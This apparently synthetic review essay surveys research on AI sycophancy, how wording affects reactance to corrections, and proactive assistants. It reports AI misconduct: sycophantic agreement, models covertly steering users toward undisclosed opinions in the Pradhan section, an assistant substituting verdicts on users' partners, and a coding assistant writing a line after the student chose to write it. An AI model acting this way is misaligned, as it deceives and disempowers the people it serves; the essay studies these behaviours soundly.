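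The balanced chatbot probably did well because of how the researchers measured trust. They asked, among other things, whether the advice seemed credible and objective, with no hidden agenda. A chatbot that presents both sides is almost bound to seem objective. If they had asked whether the chatbot cared about the user, the agreeing one might have come first, since students often described it as friendly.

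The topic also suited balance, because it has no settled answer and few of the students probably had much at stake. Balance is a poor policy when the facts are clear. If the fasting woman asked whether to give up water as well, it would be dangerous for an assistant to give her one argument for and one against.

The opposing chatbot had to disagree with whatever the student said, so if a student adopted its view, it changed sides. One student found it unreliable because it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once", and three called it pushy or rigid. Its low score therefore reflects distrust of a chatbot that always disagrees more than distrust of one that disagrees when it has a reason. The students also filled in the questionnaire only after a second discussion, with a research assistant who argued against all of them but gradually moved towards agreement. That contrast may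 have made the chatbot seem more stubborn.

Students trusted the opposing chatbot less than the balanced one, but 59% of those who talked to it changed their stated opinion, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, while the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots fell just short. The agreeing chatbot's result is odd if counter-arguments are what change minds. However, the researchers counted a move to "not sure" as a change, so some of these shifts may be ordinary wavering.

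### When agreement lowers trust

Agreement can also arouse suspicion. Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adopted the user's opinion once they knew it, while the other two kept presenting advantages and drawbacks. Within each pair, one version praised the user and the other kept a neutral, professional tone. Participants then rated how authentic the assistant seemed by answering questions about whether it was artificial, insincere or pretending to please them.

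| Authenticity (1–7) | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| In a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang found that agreeing with users made an assistant seem less authentic when it also complimented them and more authentic when its tone was neutral. People who saw the assistant as authentic also trusted it more, so the researchers conclude that agreement with compliments lowers trust and neutral agreement raises it. One man who got both agreement and compliments compared the assistant to a "yes man". Another, whose assistant agreed in a neutral tone, thought it did so because he was "making good points" and not because of its programming, although the researchers had instructed it to agree with him.

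The link to trust is less certain than the table suggests. People rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, and agreement also affected trust through reactance. Participants reported more reactance towards the assistants that kept presenting both sides (an average of 2.75, against 2.09 for those that agreed), and people with more reactance trusted the assistant less. This effect favours agreement, with or without praise, and may offset some of the suspicion that praise arouses. The praise was also hard to notice, as participants rated the praising versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

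No assistant in this experiment opposed the user. Just hearing the other side annoyed some people, though reactance scores were low overall. This need not contradict Song and colleagues' result, because the two teams asked about different reactions and a person can find a balanced reply both fair and irritating.

In an exploratory analysis, 73% of people whose assistant agreed with them in a neutral tone kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 57% of those who heard both sides in the same tone. Removing compliments may therefore not be enough to fix sycophancy. If the assistant still agrees with everything, its sycophancy may be harder to notice, because compliments warn users that it may be trying to please them.

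### Less trust, much the same influence

If users can't always spot sycophancy, a developer could warn them about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no label, and the other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

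The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table shows the effect of each of the two warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
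| Intention to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the effects on trust and intention to return were statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic assistant but not how much it influences them.

The figures support a weaker claim. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right nearly as much as their performance trust, and neither effect was large. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects under 0.15 were too small to matter, but their margins of error for this belief extend to about 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. They can rule out a worthwhile gain in willingness to repair only for the fuller warning. The experiment does show that people can have a warning in front of them throughout a conversation,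 trust the chatbot slightly less, and come away about as convinced that they were right.

Other experiments also found that an AI can influence people who trust it less. When Cheng and colleagues told participants that an AI had written a reply, participants' moral trust was about a point lower than when they were told a person had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. The chatbot that participants trusted least in Song and colleagues' study changed the largest share of opinions. An evaluator who measures only trust could therefore wrongly conclude that wary users are protected from an AI's influence.

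Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the influence may come from feeling understood and cared for, which the warnings did not reduce. People may also accept that a bias affects others but doubt that they have it themselves. Neither explanation has been tested in this setting.

### Users who ask for a verdict

Some people want an assistant to judge and instruct them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, moral judgements that are not really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

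Users in these conversations often asked Claude for a judgment, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do". In some of the severe cases, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", told the user to leave, or wrote messages for the user to send word for word, and users seldom objected.

Giving a verdict on a user's partner when the user asks for one does not fit Dworkin's definition of paternalism, because the user has consented to hear it. It can still resemble paternalism, since the assistant's judgement ends up replacing the user's. It can also be sycophantic, because Claude has heard only the user's account and the user often hopes for a harsh verdict.

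People reasonably ask doctors and experienced friends for advice and defer to them, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not harmful in itself. Their classifier detected risk of harm, and one can rarely tell from a transcript whether the advice was good.

### When the correction is the mistake

None of this evidence shows that assistants should simply disagree more often. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the researchers told the critical AI to condemn every user. They had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody checked who had been in the right. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and making them more willing to apologise was harmful. The forum's verdicts provide a firmer standard for judging the imagined conflicts, but they reflect the norms of one online community.

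Mistaken corrections can persuade users as well as annoy them. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot argued against whichever side a student chose, so the opinions it changed can't all have moved closer to the truth.

Even an accurate assistant can overstep when the disagreement is about values. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI may disempower users, even with good intentions, when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs. If the fasting woman's purpose is religious discipline, an assistant that tells her the fast is pointless is judging what Dworkin would call her ends, which are hers to choose.

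People in distress may have particular reason to want support before correction. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and some 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. In a rough keyword count, 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about flattering or validating replies and 9% expressed negative ones. Some people who were lonely or dealing with trauma said validation had helped them through a crisis. An assistant can acknowledge that a user is hurt without saying that someone else was to blame.

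Correcting a user is easiest to justify, even if it loses some trust, when the user has a fact wrong, acting on the mistake could hurt someone, and the assistant has good grounds for its answer. It is hardest to justify when nobody asked and the matter is one of taste or belief. Quarrels with other people fall in between, because the assistant can't know what the other side would say. It can still raise what the sycophantic replies tended to leave out, by asking the fasting woman what her sister might be afraid of. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar style, asking questions that help users reason through a situation, but their experiment did not test it. If people take neutral replies as approval, the assistant may also need to say plainly that it has not taken a side.

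### What users' approval rewards

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds of risk.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgement often expressed regret, and their approval was well below average. One typical complaint was "I should have listened to my own intuition". But approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, even if they had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, because approval ratings don't reflect errors that users still believe.

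These ratings show that users can rate a conversation highly even if they later regret the result or never notice it. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and they apply to whole conversations. They don't show how the same users would have rated a more independent reply. They also don't prove that users like being disempowered, since people may just be grateful for a clear answer.

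Users may also lose trust in a flattering assistant over time. In Noshin and colleagues' data, some people had stopped trusting ChatGPT because it gave way whenever they objected, so they learned nothing from its agreement. Others had written standing instructions telling it to challenge them, or had moved to a rival that criticised them more. One person had abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it came from flattery. Reddit users who discuss sycophancy are not typical, but they have noticed that the AI agrees with everyone, which a study participant can't learn from a single session.

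Approval matters beyond the individual conversation because developers build reward models from human preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts that were written to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement, with up to 32 candidate replies per prompt. Choosing the replies the model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The raw ratings would suggest a worse result, but this selection still did not protect users.

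Users may give a correction a thumbs down because the assistant was wrong, because it was rude, or because it was right about something they did not want to hear. An evaluator can check a factual correction against a reliable source, but there may be no such source for advice about a quarrel. The best available evidence may then be what the user thinks of the advice some weeks later, after speaking to the other person.

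## Wording the same message differently

When a user resents a correction, the cause may be its content or its wording. To tell which, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only the wording. This is hard because new wording easily changes the message too. "Have you thought about a smaller meal?" is more polite than "Don't eat that", but it is no longer an instruction not to eat the food.

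### Commands, suggestions and slips

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had a chatbot correct 158 people in the United States who were pretending to be about to do something unwise. Each person imagined two situations, one that affected mainly themselves and one that affected society. In one, they had high blood pressure and had resolved to eat better, but now wanted fast food. In others, they meant to buy a large television or fly to visit a relative. They typed their plan, and GPT-4o replied in one or two sentences. Each participant saw only one of three styles:

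- The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke", and named a better choice.
- The polite chatbot made suggestions: "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- The hesitating chatbot seemed to let a criticism slip and then correct itself. One reply began, "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle", and went on to suggest a salad.

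Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how it affected their plan. One of the researchers sorted these descriptions without knowing which style each person had seen.

| Measure | Direct | Polite | Hesitating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
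| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Plan unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite chatbot made people feel less angry and less threatened than either of the others did, and they found it more persuasive. Average ratings were low throughout, so even the orders made few people furious, and the polite replies scored below the scale's midpoint for persuasiveness. The comments were more heated. One person, told to go to bed, wanted to stay up and watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This is a clear case of reactance, because the person agreed with the advice and still resisted it.

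The experiment is weaker evidence about manner than it appears from the table, because the styles also differed in content. Cox and colleagues told the model that direct replies needed no reasoning but let the other two styles include reasons. The direct chatbot gave a bare command, while the polite one could add that a meal of vegetables was healthier. The direct chatbot also forbade the user's plan, whereas the polite one often just mentioned an alternative. People may have preferred the polite replies because they contained a reason or left out the prohibition. The researchers point out that participants commented mostly on style, but people can't always identify what annoyed them.

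The hesitating style ended with a suggestion about as gentle as the polite one, yet it provoked as much anger and sense of threat as the command. The courteous ending did not make up for the criticism before it. Some people enjoyed the style and compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend, but another felt shamed and thought they would probably be too upset to eat. A playful dig is therefore a risky way to soften a correction, especially on a subject such as food.

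There is less evidence for the "boring" in the paper's title than for the anger. The questionnaire did not ask about boredom. It asked whether the message had surprised, startled or astonished people, and an unsurprising reply is not necessarily dull. Ratings of whether the message grabbed people's attention and made them stop and think were almost the same for all three styles. The evidence of boredom comes from written comments, in which many participants called the polite chatbot bland, generic or monotone, and a few found it patronising. People who hear it every day might tire of it, but each participant encountered it only twice.

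Participants also had nothing at stake, because the dinner and television were not real. In real life they might be angrier, or they might listen more carefully. The scenarios do resemble real use in one way, because the user had not asked for a correction. One participant objected, "I did not need a lesson on spending". The subject may also affect reactions, since the direct chatbot tended to cause more anger in the situations that affected society (2.63 against 2.26), though that difference could be chance. One person thought it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not".

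### Softening the words and keeping the verdict

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, controlled the message more closely. They studied receptiveness, a way of disagreeing that shows willingness to engage with the other person's view. A receptive speaker hedges, points out common ground, acknowledges the other person's perspective and puts things positively, but doesn't have to concede. If a user likes a poem and asks whether the assistant does, a receptive assistant could say that it understands the appeal but thinks the poem has important flaws. A dismissive one would say the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it.

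The researchers took posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, choosing cases in which the forum had blamed the poster. They had language models rewrite 50 comments by people and 50 replies by models to make them more receptive, while still telling the poster that they were in the wrong. They then showed 200 people five posts each, with the original and the rewritten reply side by side, and excluded four participants who failed an attention check. The researchers preregistered the study.

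Participants rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 7. They also judged which reply the poster would be more likely to listen to, and which writer they would rather consult about their own problems. Both judgments used a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite). The table shows the average advantage of the rewrite, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Original by a person | Original by a model |
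|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Poster more likely to listen | +1.00 (0.90 to 1.09) | +0.24 (0.14 to 0.34) |
| Would rather consult the writer | +0.99 (0.89 to 1.08) | +0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |

The gains for the human comments are large, but advice on the forum can be brutal, so there was plenty to improve. One commenter told a poster to "Grow up and be a damn parent". Much of the benefit may have come from removing hostility, which is easier to justify than adding warmth.

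The column for models matters more to someone designing an assistant. The models' original replies were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than the human comments. Rewriting made them another 2.2 more receptive, nearly as large an increase as the 2.7 for the human comments, but raised the quality rating of the models' replies by only about an eighth of a point. Making an already civil assistant more civil seems to help little.

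Sympathy with the poster does not explain the preference, because participants who thought the poster was in the wrong liked the rewritten human comments at least as much as other participants did. Both replies blamed the poster, so the preference also can't be explained by one reply siding with the poster, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, all of the participants were onlookers guessing whether someone else would listen, and nobody had just told them that they had behaved badly. They also saw both replies together, which made the difference in tone hard to miss.

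#### Whether the verdict survived

Isley and colleagues had a model check a larger set of rewritten human comments, and it found the same verdict in 97.9% of them. But they told the model to count a softer verdict as the same, so a change from "you're in the wrong" to "you're a little in the wrong" would pass. For the experiment itself, they also checked by hand that both versions blamed the poster.

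The researchers did not ask participants what verdict they took from each reply. This matters because people in Cheng and colleagues' research often took neutral replies as approval, and they might hear softened criticism the same way. Asking participants how much each reply blamed the poster would have tested this. Without that question, the experiment shows that both versions contained the verdict, but not that readers noticed it equally in both.

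A model's verdict can also change when it tries to phrase an answer tactfully. Isley and colleagues gave models the same 200 disputes twice, once in the user's own words and once as a story about "Person A". They scored each pair of answers 1 if the model was easier on the user than on Person A, 0 if it was harsher, and 0.5 if it blamed them equally, so an average of 0.5 means the model did not favour the user.

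| Average score | Usual reply | Told to be receptive | Replied first, then revised the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.56 means cases where the model was more lenient with the user outnumbered the opposite cases by 12 in every 100. So telling a model to sound more understanding also made it more lenient. Having it settle its answer first and then soften the wording mostly avoided this, and developers could do the same.

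Evaluators can also mistake tact for sycophancy. The researchers applied four common measures of sycophancy to the human comments before and after rewriting. The measures flagged almost every rewritten comment as validating or more positive, although nearly all the rewritten comments still blamed the poster. A test that counts kind phrases will penalise an assistant for tact even when it has conceded nothing.

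### Reminding people that they can refuse

A speaker can also keep a request just as blunt but add that the listener is free to refuse. *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (Guéguen and Pascual, 2000) introduced this as the "but you are free" technique, in an experiment where the researchers' assistants asked people for money.

Carpenter and Pascual (2016), in *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations*, compared a request that reminded people they were free to refuse with a direct request and a polite one. In a survey of 131 people in the United States, the reminder was associated with a lower sense of threat than either alternative. In a field study of 840 people in France, Norway and the United States, it also led to more compliance than either.

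This comparison helps separate two differences that were combined in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, where the gentler note was both more courteous and more respectful of the student's choice. Carpenter and Pascual's results suggest that acknowledging the choice has an effect that courtesy alone does not. Consistent with this, *Please and no, thank you*, which reports 12 experiments on polite requests and replies, found that adding a polite word to a request did not significantly increase compliance.

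*The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* provides the best estimate of the technique's strength, combining 52 studies with 28,759 participants. The average effect was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations, and was stronger face to face, a setting that a text assistant lacks. The true effect may be smaller, because most recent studies had too few participants and journals may have published successes more readily than failures.

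Nearly all of this concerns requests for favours, which differ from corrections. A stranger who asks for money needs the other person's agreement, whereas an assistant that comments on someone's dinner has no power to stop it. "It's your decision" may therefore sound obvious or indifferent. It can also be false, as when an assistant tells the fasting woman the choice is hers but restricts that choice by withholding the menu.

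Psychologists study this technique because it gets people to comply, so reminding people of their freedom can also be a way to steer them.

### Human-like messengers

Hesitations, warmth and acknowledgement make an assistant seem more like a person, and researchers disagree on whether that increases or reduces resistance. Most of the evidence comes from robots. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment on dietary advice by Ghazali and colleagues, in which commanding language provoked more reactance when presented as text than when delivered by a robot with non-verbal cues. They also cite an experiment on sustainability with the opposite result, in which more human-like agents provoked more reactance, particularly when they used controlling language.

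Later laboratory studies leave the question open. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), a robot that moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling provoked more reactance than plainer agents, especially among people who felt involved in the task. In *Poker Face Influence* (2018), a robot with few social cues provoked less reactance than either a more expressive robot or plain text. If that result holds, reactance does not simply rise or fall as an agent becomes more human-like.

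The kind of cue probably matters more than the number. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* reports that a robot with upturned eyebrows and lips won more trust and provoked less reactance than one with a downturned face. People can also rate an agent differently on the separate components of trust that Mayer and colleagues describe. In *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language on Agent's Expertise, Sociability, and Trustworthiness* (2017), people chose the most expressive robot as the most expert adviser but the text-only agent as the most trusted.

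These robots are unlike a chat window, so the findings about them offer little guidance on whether an assistant should write "um". The closest evidence comes from the hesitating chatbot, which people often described as human-like and found as annoying as the blunt one.

### One correction in four wordings

Suppose the fasting woman mentions that she will break her three-day fast with a large restaurant dinner. The assistant's message is that a large meal then could make her ill and that she should start with something small. All four versions below contain the warning, the reason and the recommendation, unlike the direct replies in Cox and colleagues' experiment.

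| Wording | Example | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Don't start with a large dinner. It could make you ill after three days without food. Eat something small first." | Makes the message hard to miss, with nothing to reduce the threat to her freedom |
| Polite suggestion | "You might want to eat something small first, as a large dinner could make you ill after three days without food." | Reduces the imposition, and so the threat to her negative face |
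| Receptive disagreement | "After three days, I can see why you'd look forward to a proper dinner. A large one could make you ill, though, so eat something small first." | Shows that the assistant has understood her wish, which protects her positive face |
| Reminder of freedom | "Eat something small first, because a large dinner could make you ill after three days without food. It's your decision, of course." | Restores the freedom that the instruction seemed to threaten |

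No experiment has compared all four versions, and each can fail. The polite version comes closest to changing the content, since "you might want to" can suggest that the risk is minor. A woman who skims the receptive version may remember mainly that the assistant understood about the dinner. That version also guesses at what she is looking forward to, so a careless one could become an interpretive override, such as by assuming she cares about the dinner when she only wants to be sociable.

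The command is likely to annoy her most, but it may still be the best choice in an emergency. If she writes that she has fainted and is alone, a misunderstanding would be far worse than some irritation. For an ordinary dinner plan, any of the gentler versions would do, as long as she still understands that a large meal could make her ill.

### Gentle wording that hides steering

Softer wording can also make persuasion harder to notice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) looked for this in six models, using 220 questions on which people reasonably disagree. The questions covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they told it which way the user was leaning and asked it to help the user think the question through. The user sometimes leaned towards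 the model's side and sometimes against it.

One question was whether a small team of programmers should routinely work in pairs. Claude Sonnet 5's own answer was no. It offered to "pressure-test" both users' opinions. It told the user who favoured pairs that the research was more mixed than supporters usually admit, and asked whether they had confused "sometimes valuable" with "always default". For the user who favoured working alone, it built up the argument and called it a solid case. Each user saw only one reply, so neither could notice the difference.

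Across all questions, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with the model's choice, and in 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model presented no view as its own. The models could have set their opinions aside, because all six argued either side at nearly full strength when the researchers asked them to.

Pradhan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model agreed with the user, based on the model's internal activity, which they could access for three models. On policy questions, one of these, Ministral 14B, almost always argued for whatever the user favoured, but the classifier still identified the model's own choice 88% of the time, compared with 53% for guessing. When the researchers altered the internal activity to push against the model's own choice, two of the three models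 reversed their advice. This suggests that the model's choice influenced these replies, although the reader could not see it.

The 85% overstates how much steering was hidden. It includes replies from Grok 4.6, which told a user who favoured cancelling student debt, "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale". Grok did not call this its opinion, but its disagreement was obvious. One reply that the researchers print as an example of covert steering contains the phrase "My tentative take", which most people would understand as an opinion. The share of replies in which a user would fail to notice the steering must be lower, but the researchers did not ask any users.

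The 46% and 16% figures also need careful interpretation, because some of the questions, such as whether an executive should use a competitor's secret information or whether passengers should crowd the aisle as soon as a plane lands, have a better answer. A model that criticises the weaker side of such a question is giving good advice. The comparison shows that models lean towards their own choice, but not how often that lean was unwarranted.

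The models also differed a great deal. On public policy, three mostly followed the user, Grok often overrode the user, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B usually declined to reach a verdict. All six pushed much harder on moral questions than on policy. A user who switches assistants may therefore get different advice on the same question without knowing that the difference comes from the assistants' own leanings.

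Gentle wording is a problem here because it may not trigger reactance, which can protect people. A command alerts the listener that someone wants to change her mind, so she can decide whether to resist. Suppose the fasting woman is choosing between one day and three, leans towards three, and asks for help. An assistant could acknowledge her reasons, list several drawbacks of the longer fast and only one of the shorter, then say the choice is hers. She would probably feel respected. But if the assistant had favoured one day from the start, it would have steered her without her knowledge, possibly for her own good, which comes close to Dworkin's definition of paternalism.

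Isley and colleagues want models to keep their own judgement while engaging kindly with the user, while Pradhan and colleagues worry about models whose judgement shapes their advice. An assistant can address both concerns by stating its view. "I'd choose one day, mainly because you haven't fasted before, but here is the case for three" is receptive and independent, and the woman can see which option the assistant favours. Stating a view may not reduce the assistant's influence much, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings barely did, but she at least knows what to question.

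### How much manner can do

Wording affects how people feel about a correction. Replacing a command with a polite suggestion lowered anger by about 0.7 points out of 7, though some of that may be due to the added reasons. Rewriting harsh human comments to be receptive raised their quality rating by 1.5 points without changing the verdict. But both comparisons start from poor wording, and few commercial assistants give orders or insult their users. The gain was 0.13 when the starting point was replies that models already write.

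Content seems to matter more than wording when the assistant withholds something. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, explaining a refusal removed only a small part of the frustration it caused, and how well a reply matched people's expectations accounted for most of the variance in satisfaction. But the experiments on politeness used different participants, questions and scales, so comparing their results with these cannot show whether content or wording matters more.

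An experiment that varied both could. Researchers would write each reply in a blunt and a gentle version, and would do so for a full answer, a correction and a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it produced these averages for anger:

| | Gentle | Blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Refusal | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Refusing would then add 2.5 points on average and bluntness 1 point, so content would matter more than wording. Bluntness would also add three times as many points in a refusal as in an answer. An experiment that varied only content or only wording could not detect that difference. A designer with these results would work on the wording of refusals and leave ordinary answers alone.

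The participants would need to bring their own requests, and the researchers would have to ask them afterwards what the assistant had advised and what it had left out. If people who read the gentle version were less angry but also less likely to know that the assistant had refused or disagreed, the wording would have changed the message.

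## Interrupting and acting without being asked

An assistant can send a message, edit a document or book a meeting without being asked, which researchers call proactive behaviour. Refusals and corrections, by contrast, respond to something the user wrote. People welcome some proactive behaviour and resent the rest, and their reaction can depend on timing, so a message that is useful at one moment can be infuriating five minutes later.

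Suppose the fasting woman has given her assistant access to her email and calendar, and a friend writes to suggest lunch on Thursday. The assistant could save her a minute by adding the lunch to her calendar, but Thursday falls in the middle of her fast, so she may intend to decline. Whether she finds the new entry helpful or intrusive depends mainly on whether she wanted it, but also on what she was doing when it appeared and how easily she can undo it.

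### Weighing help against interruption

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), turned considerations like these into a rule. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the help, and u is the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

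value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

The program should act if acting has the higher value. The two are equal at a threshold, p*:

p* = cost of a wrong interruption ÷ (cost of a wrong interruption + benefit of wanted help)

The harm of acting without being asked is how much worse it is than doing nothing when the user doesn't want help, and the benefit is how much better it is when she does.

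The lunch example can be worked through with invented numbers. If the woman wants the entry, adding it is worth 1 and leaving her to do it is worth 0.4, so the benefit of acting is 0.6. If she doesn't want it, leaving her alone is worth 1 and adding it is worth 0.1, so the loss from acting is 0.9. The threshold is 0.9 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 60%. If the assistant is 80% sure that she wants the entry, acting is worth 0.82 and doing nothing 0.52, so it should add the lunch. If it is only 50% sure, acting is worth 0.55 and doing nothing 0.70, so it should leave the calendar alone.

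Horvitz also considers having the system ask the user before acting. A question is less convenient for her than an action she wants, but less annoying than one she doesn't want. Suppose that asking is worth 0.85 if she wants the entry and 0.7 if she doesn't.

| Probability that she wants the entry | Add it | Ask her | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.46 | Add it |
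| 60% | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 | Ask her |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.82 | Do nothing |

With these values, the assistant should act when it is more than 80% sure, ask when it is between 40% and 80% sure, and otherwise stay silent.

How sure a program needs to be before it acts depends on the user's situation. It needs to be surer when the user is absorbed in another task, because a wrong interruption is more disruptive then. A wrong interruption is less disruptive on a large screen, where a new window covers nothing important. A user in a hurry loses more if help doesn't come, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence.

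LookOut also waited longer before acting after a long message, because Horvitz found that people spent longer on long emails before they wanted the calendar. If it could not identify the exact time of a meeting with confidence, it opened the whole week instead of guessing an hour. If it asked a question and got no answer, it apologised and disappeared. Horvitz compared the intended manner to a "courteous butler", but did not test whether people preferred it to a program that waited for instructions.

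Someone has to decide how annoying an interruption is before the rule can work. LookOut came with default values, which users could change. The rule also counts help as a benefit only if the user wants it. A designer could instead use the probability that an action would be good for the user, whether or not she wants it. An assistant built that way might order food to end the woman's fast early, which would be a success by this calculation but paternalism in Dworkin's sense.

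### Clippy

Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as the animated paperclip Clippy, appeared in Office 97 and offered tips that users had not requested. Part of its technology came from Horvitz's research group. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes the group's prototypes, which estimated what help a user needed and whether they would mind being bothered. Offers appeared in a small window that did not interrupt typing and closed with a brief apology if ignored. The window also had a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more".

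Office 97 used the methods from Horvitz's group only when users asked for help. It used simpler rules to determine when the character would offer a tip unprompted. The group had worried that these tips would distract people, and hoped that later versions would estimate whether a user wanted to be interrupted.

Four years later, Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP, but users could turn it back on. The company said the new software was so easy to use that Clippy was obsolete, although its announcement began by acknowledging that some people hated the character.

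Clippy's failure is only weak evidence for Horvitz's approach. Horvitz was defending his own group's design, and Microsoft never sold a version of Clippy that used it to time tips, so nobody knows whether users would have liked it better. Even a perfectly timed Clippy might have irritated people, because Swartz found in *Why People Hate the Paperclip* that their responses also depended on how the software labelled the assistant, whether it looked like a character, and whether it followed social etiquette or told jokes. A lack of testing can't fully explain the failure either, since Microsoft had put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97.

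### Proactive help for programmers

Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption*, compared proactive and reactive versions of a modern assistant. They asked 18 computer science students to write three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, with up to 30 minutes for each. The students used a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each program:

- The reactive version responded only to messages and to comments in the code.
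- The hidden proactive version also sent messages and edited code unasked, but did not show where it was working.
- The visible proactive version did the same with its own cursor, a label such as "Writing code...", and conversations attached to particular lines.

| | Reactive | Hidden proactive | Visible proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
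| Disruption (1–7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1–7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Students took in each response more than 40% faster with the proactive versions, but the time they needed to finish their programs averaged just under 17 minutes and did not differ significantly between versions. Some of the unrequested messages only acknowledged that a student had completed a block of code, so part of the speedup may come from messages with little to read.

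Students found both proactive versions much more disruptive than the reactive one. Pu and colleagues conclude that making the assistant visible reduced the disruption, but with so few students, the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 could be due to chance.

The assistant intervened unasked 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Engagement was highest when the assistant responded to a paste of several lines (73%), and was 67% when it responded to a test run. Both are natural breaks, when a programmer has finished one step and is about to check the result.

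Other signals were less reliable. The assistant offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, assuming the student was stuck, but students said they were probably thinking. It also treated code comments as possible requests. Students engaged with 69% of these interventions, but a high average can hide differences in what people mean by a comment. One student explained that comments were "helpful little notes for myself" and not instructions.

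Students welcomed help most while they were fixing errors. Debugging accounted for 26% of exchanges with the assistant but only 7% of disruptions. Pu and colleagues also warn against interrupting people while they write code they have already planned, because that stage had the most disruptions (33%). But it also had the most exchanges (38%), so an exchange at that stage was no more likely than average to be disruptive.

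Some students complained that the assistant took over their work. One felt they were "fighting against the AI" when it changed code they were still planning, and another felt less ownership the more it did. In one case, the assistant asked whether it or the student should write a line. The student chose to write it, but the assistant replied, "Great I'll do it", and wrote the line itself.

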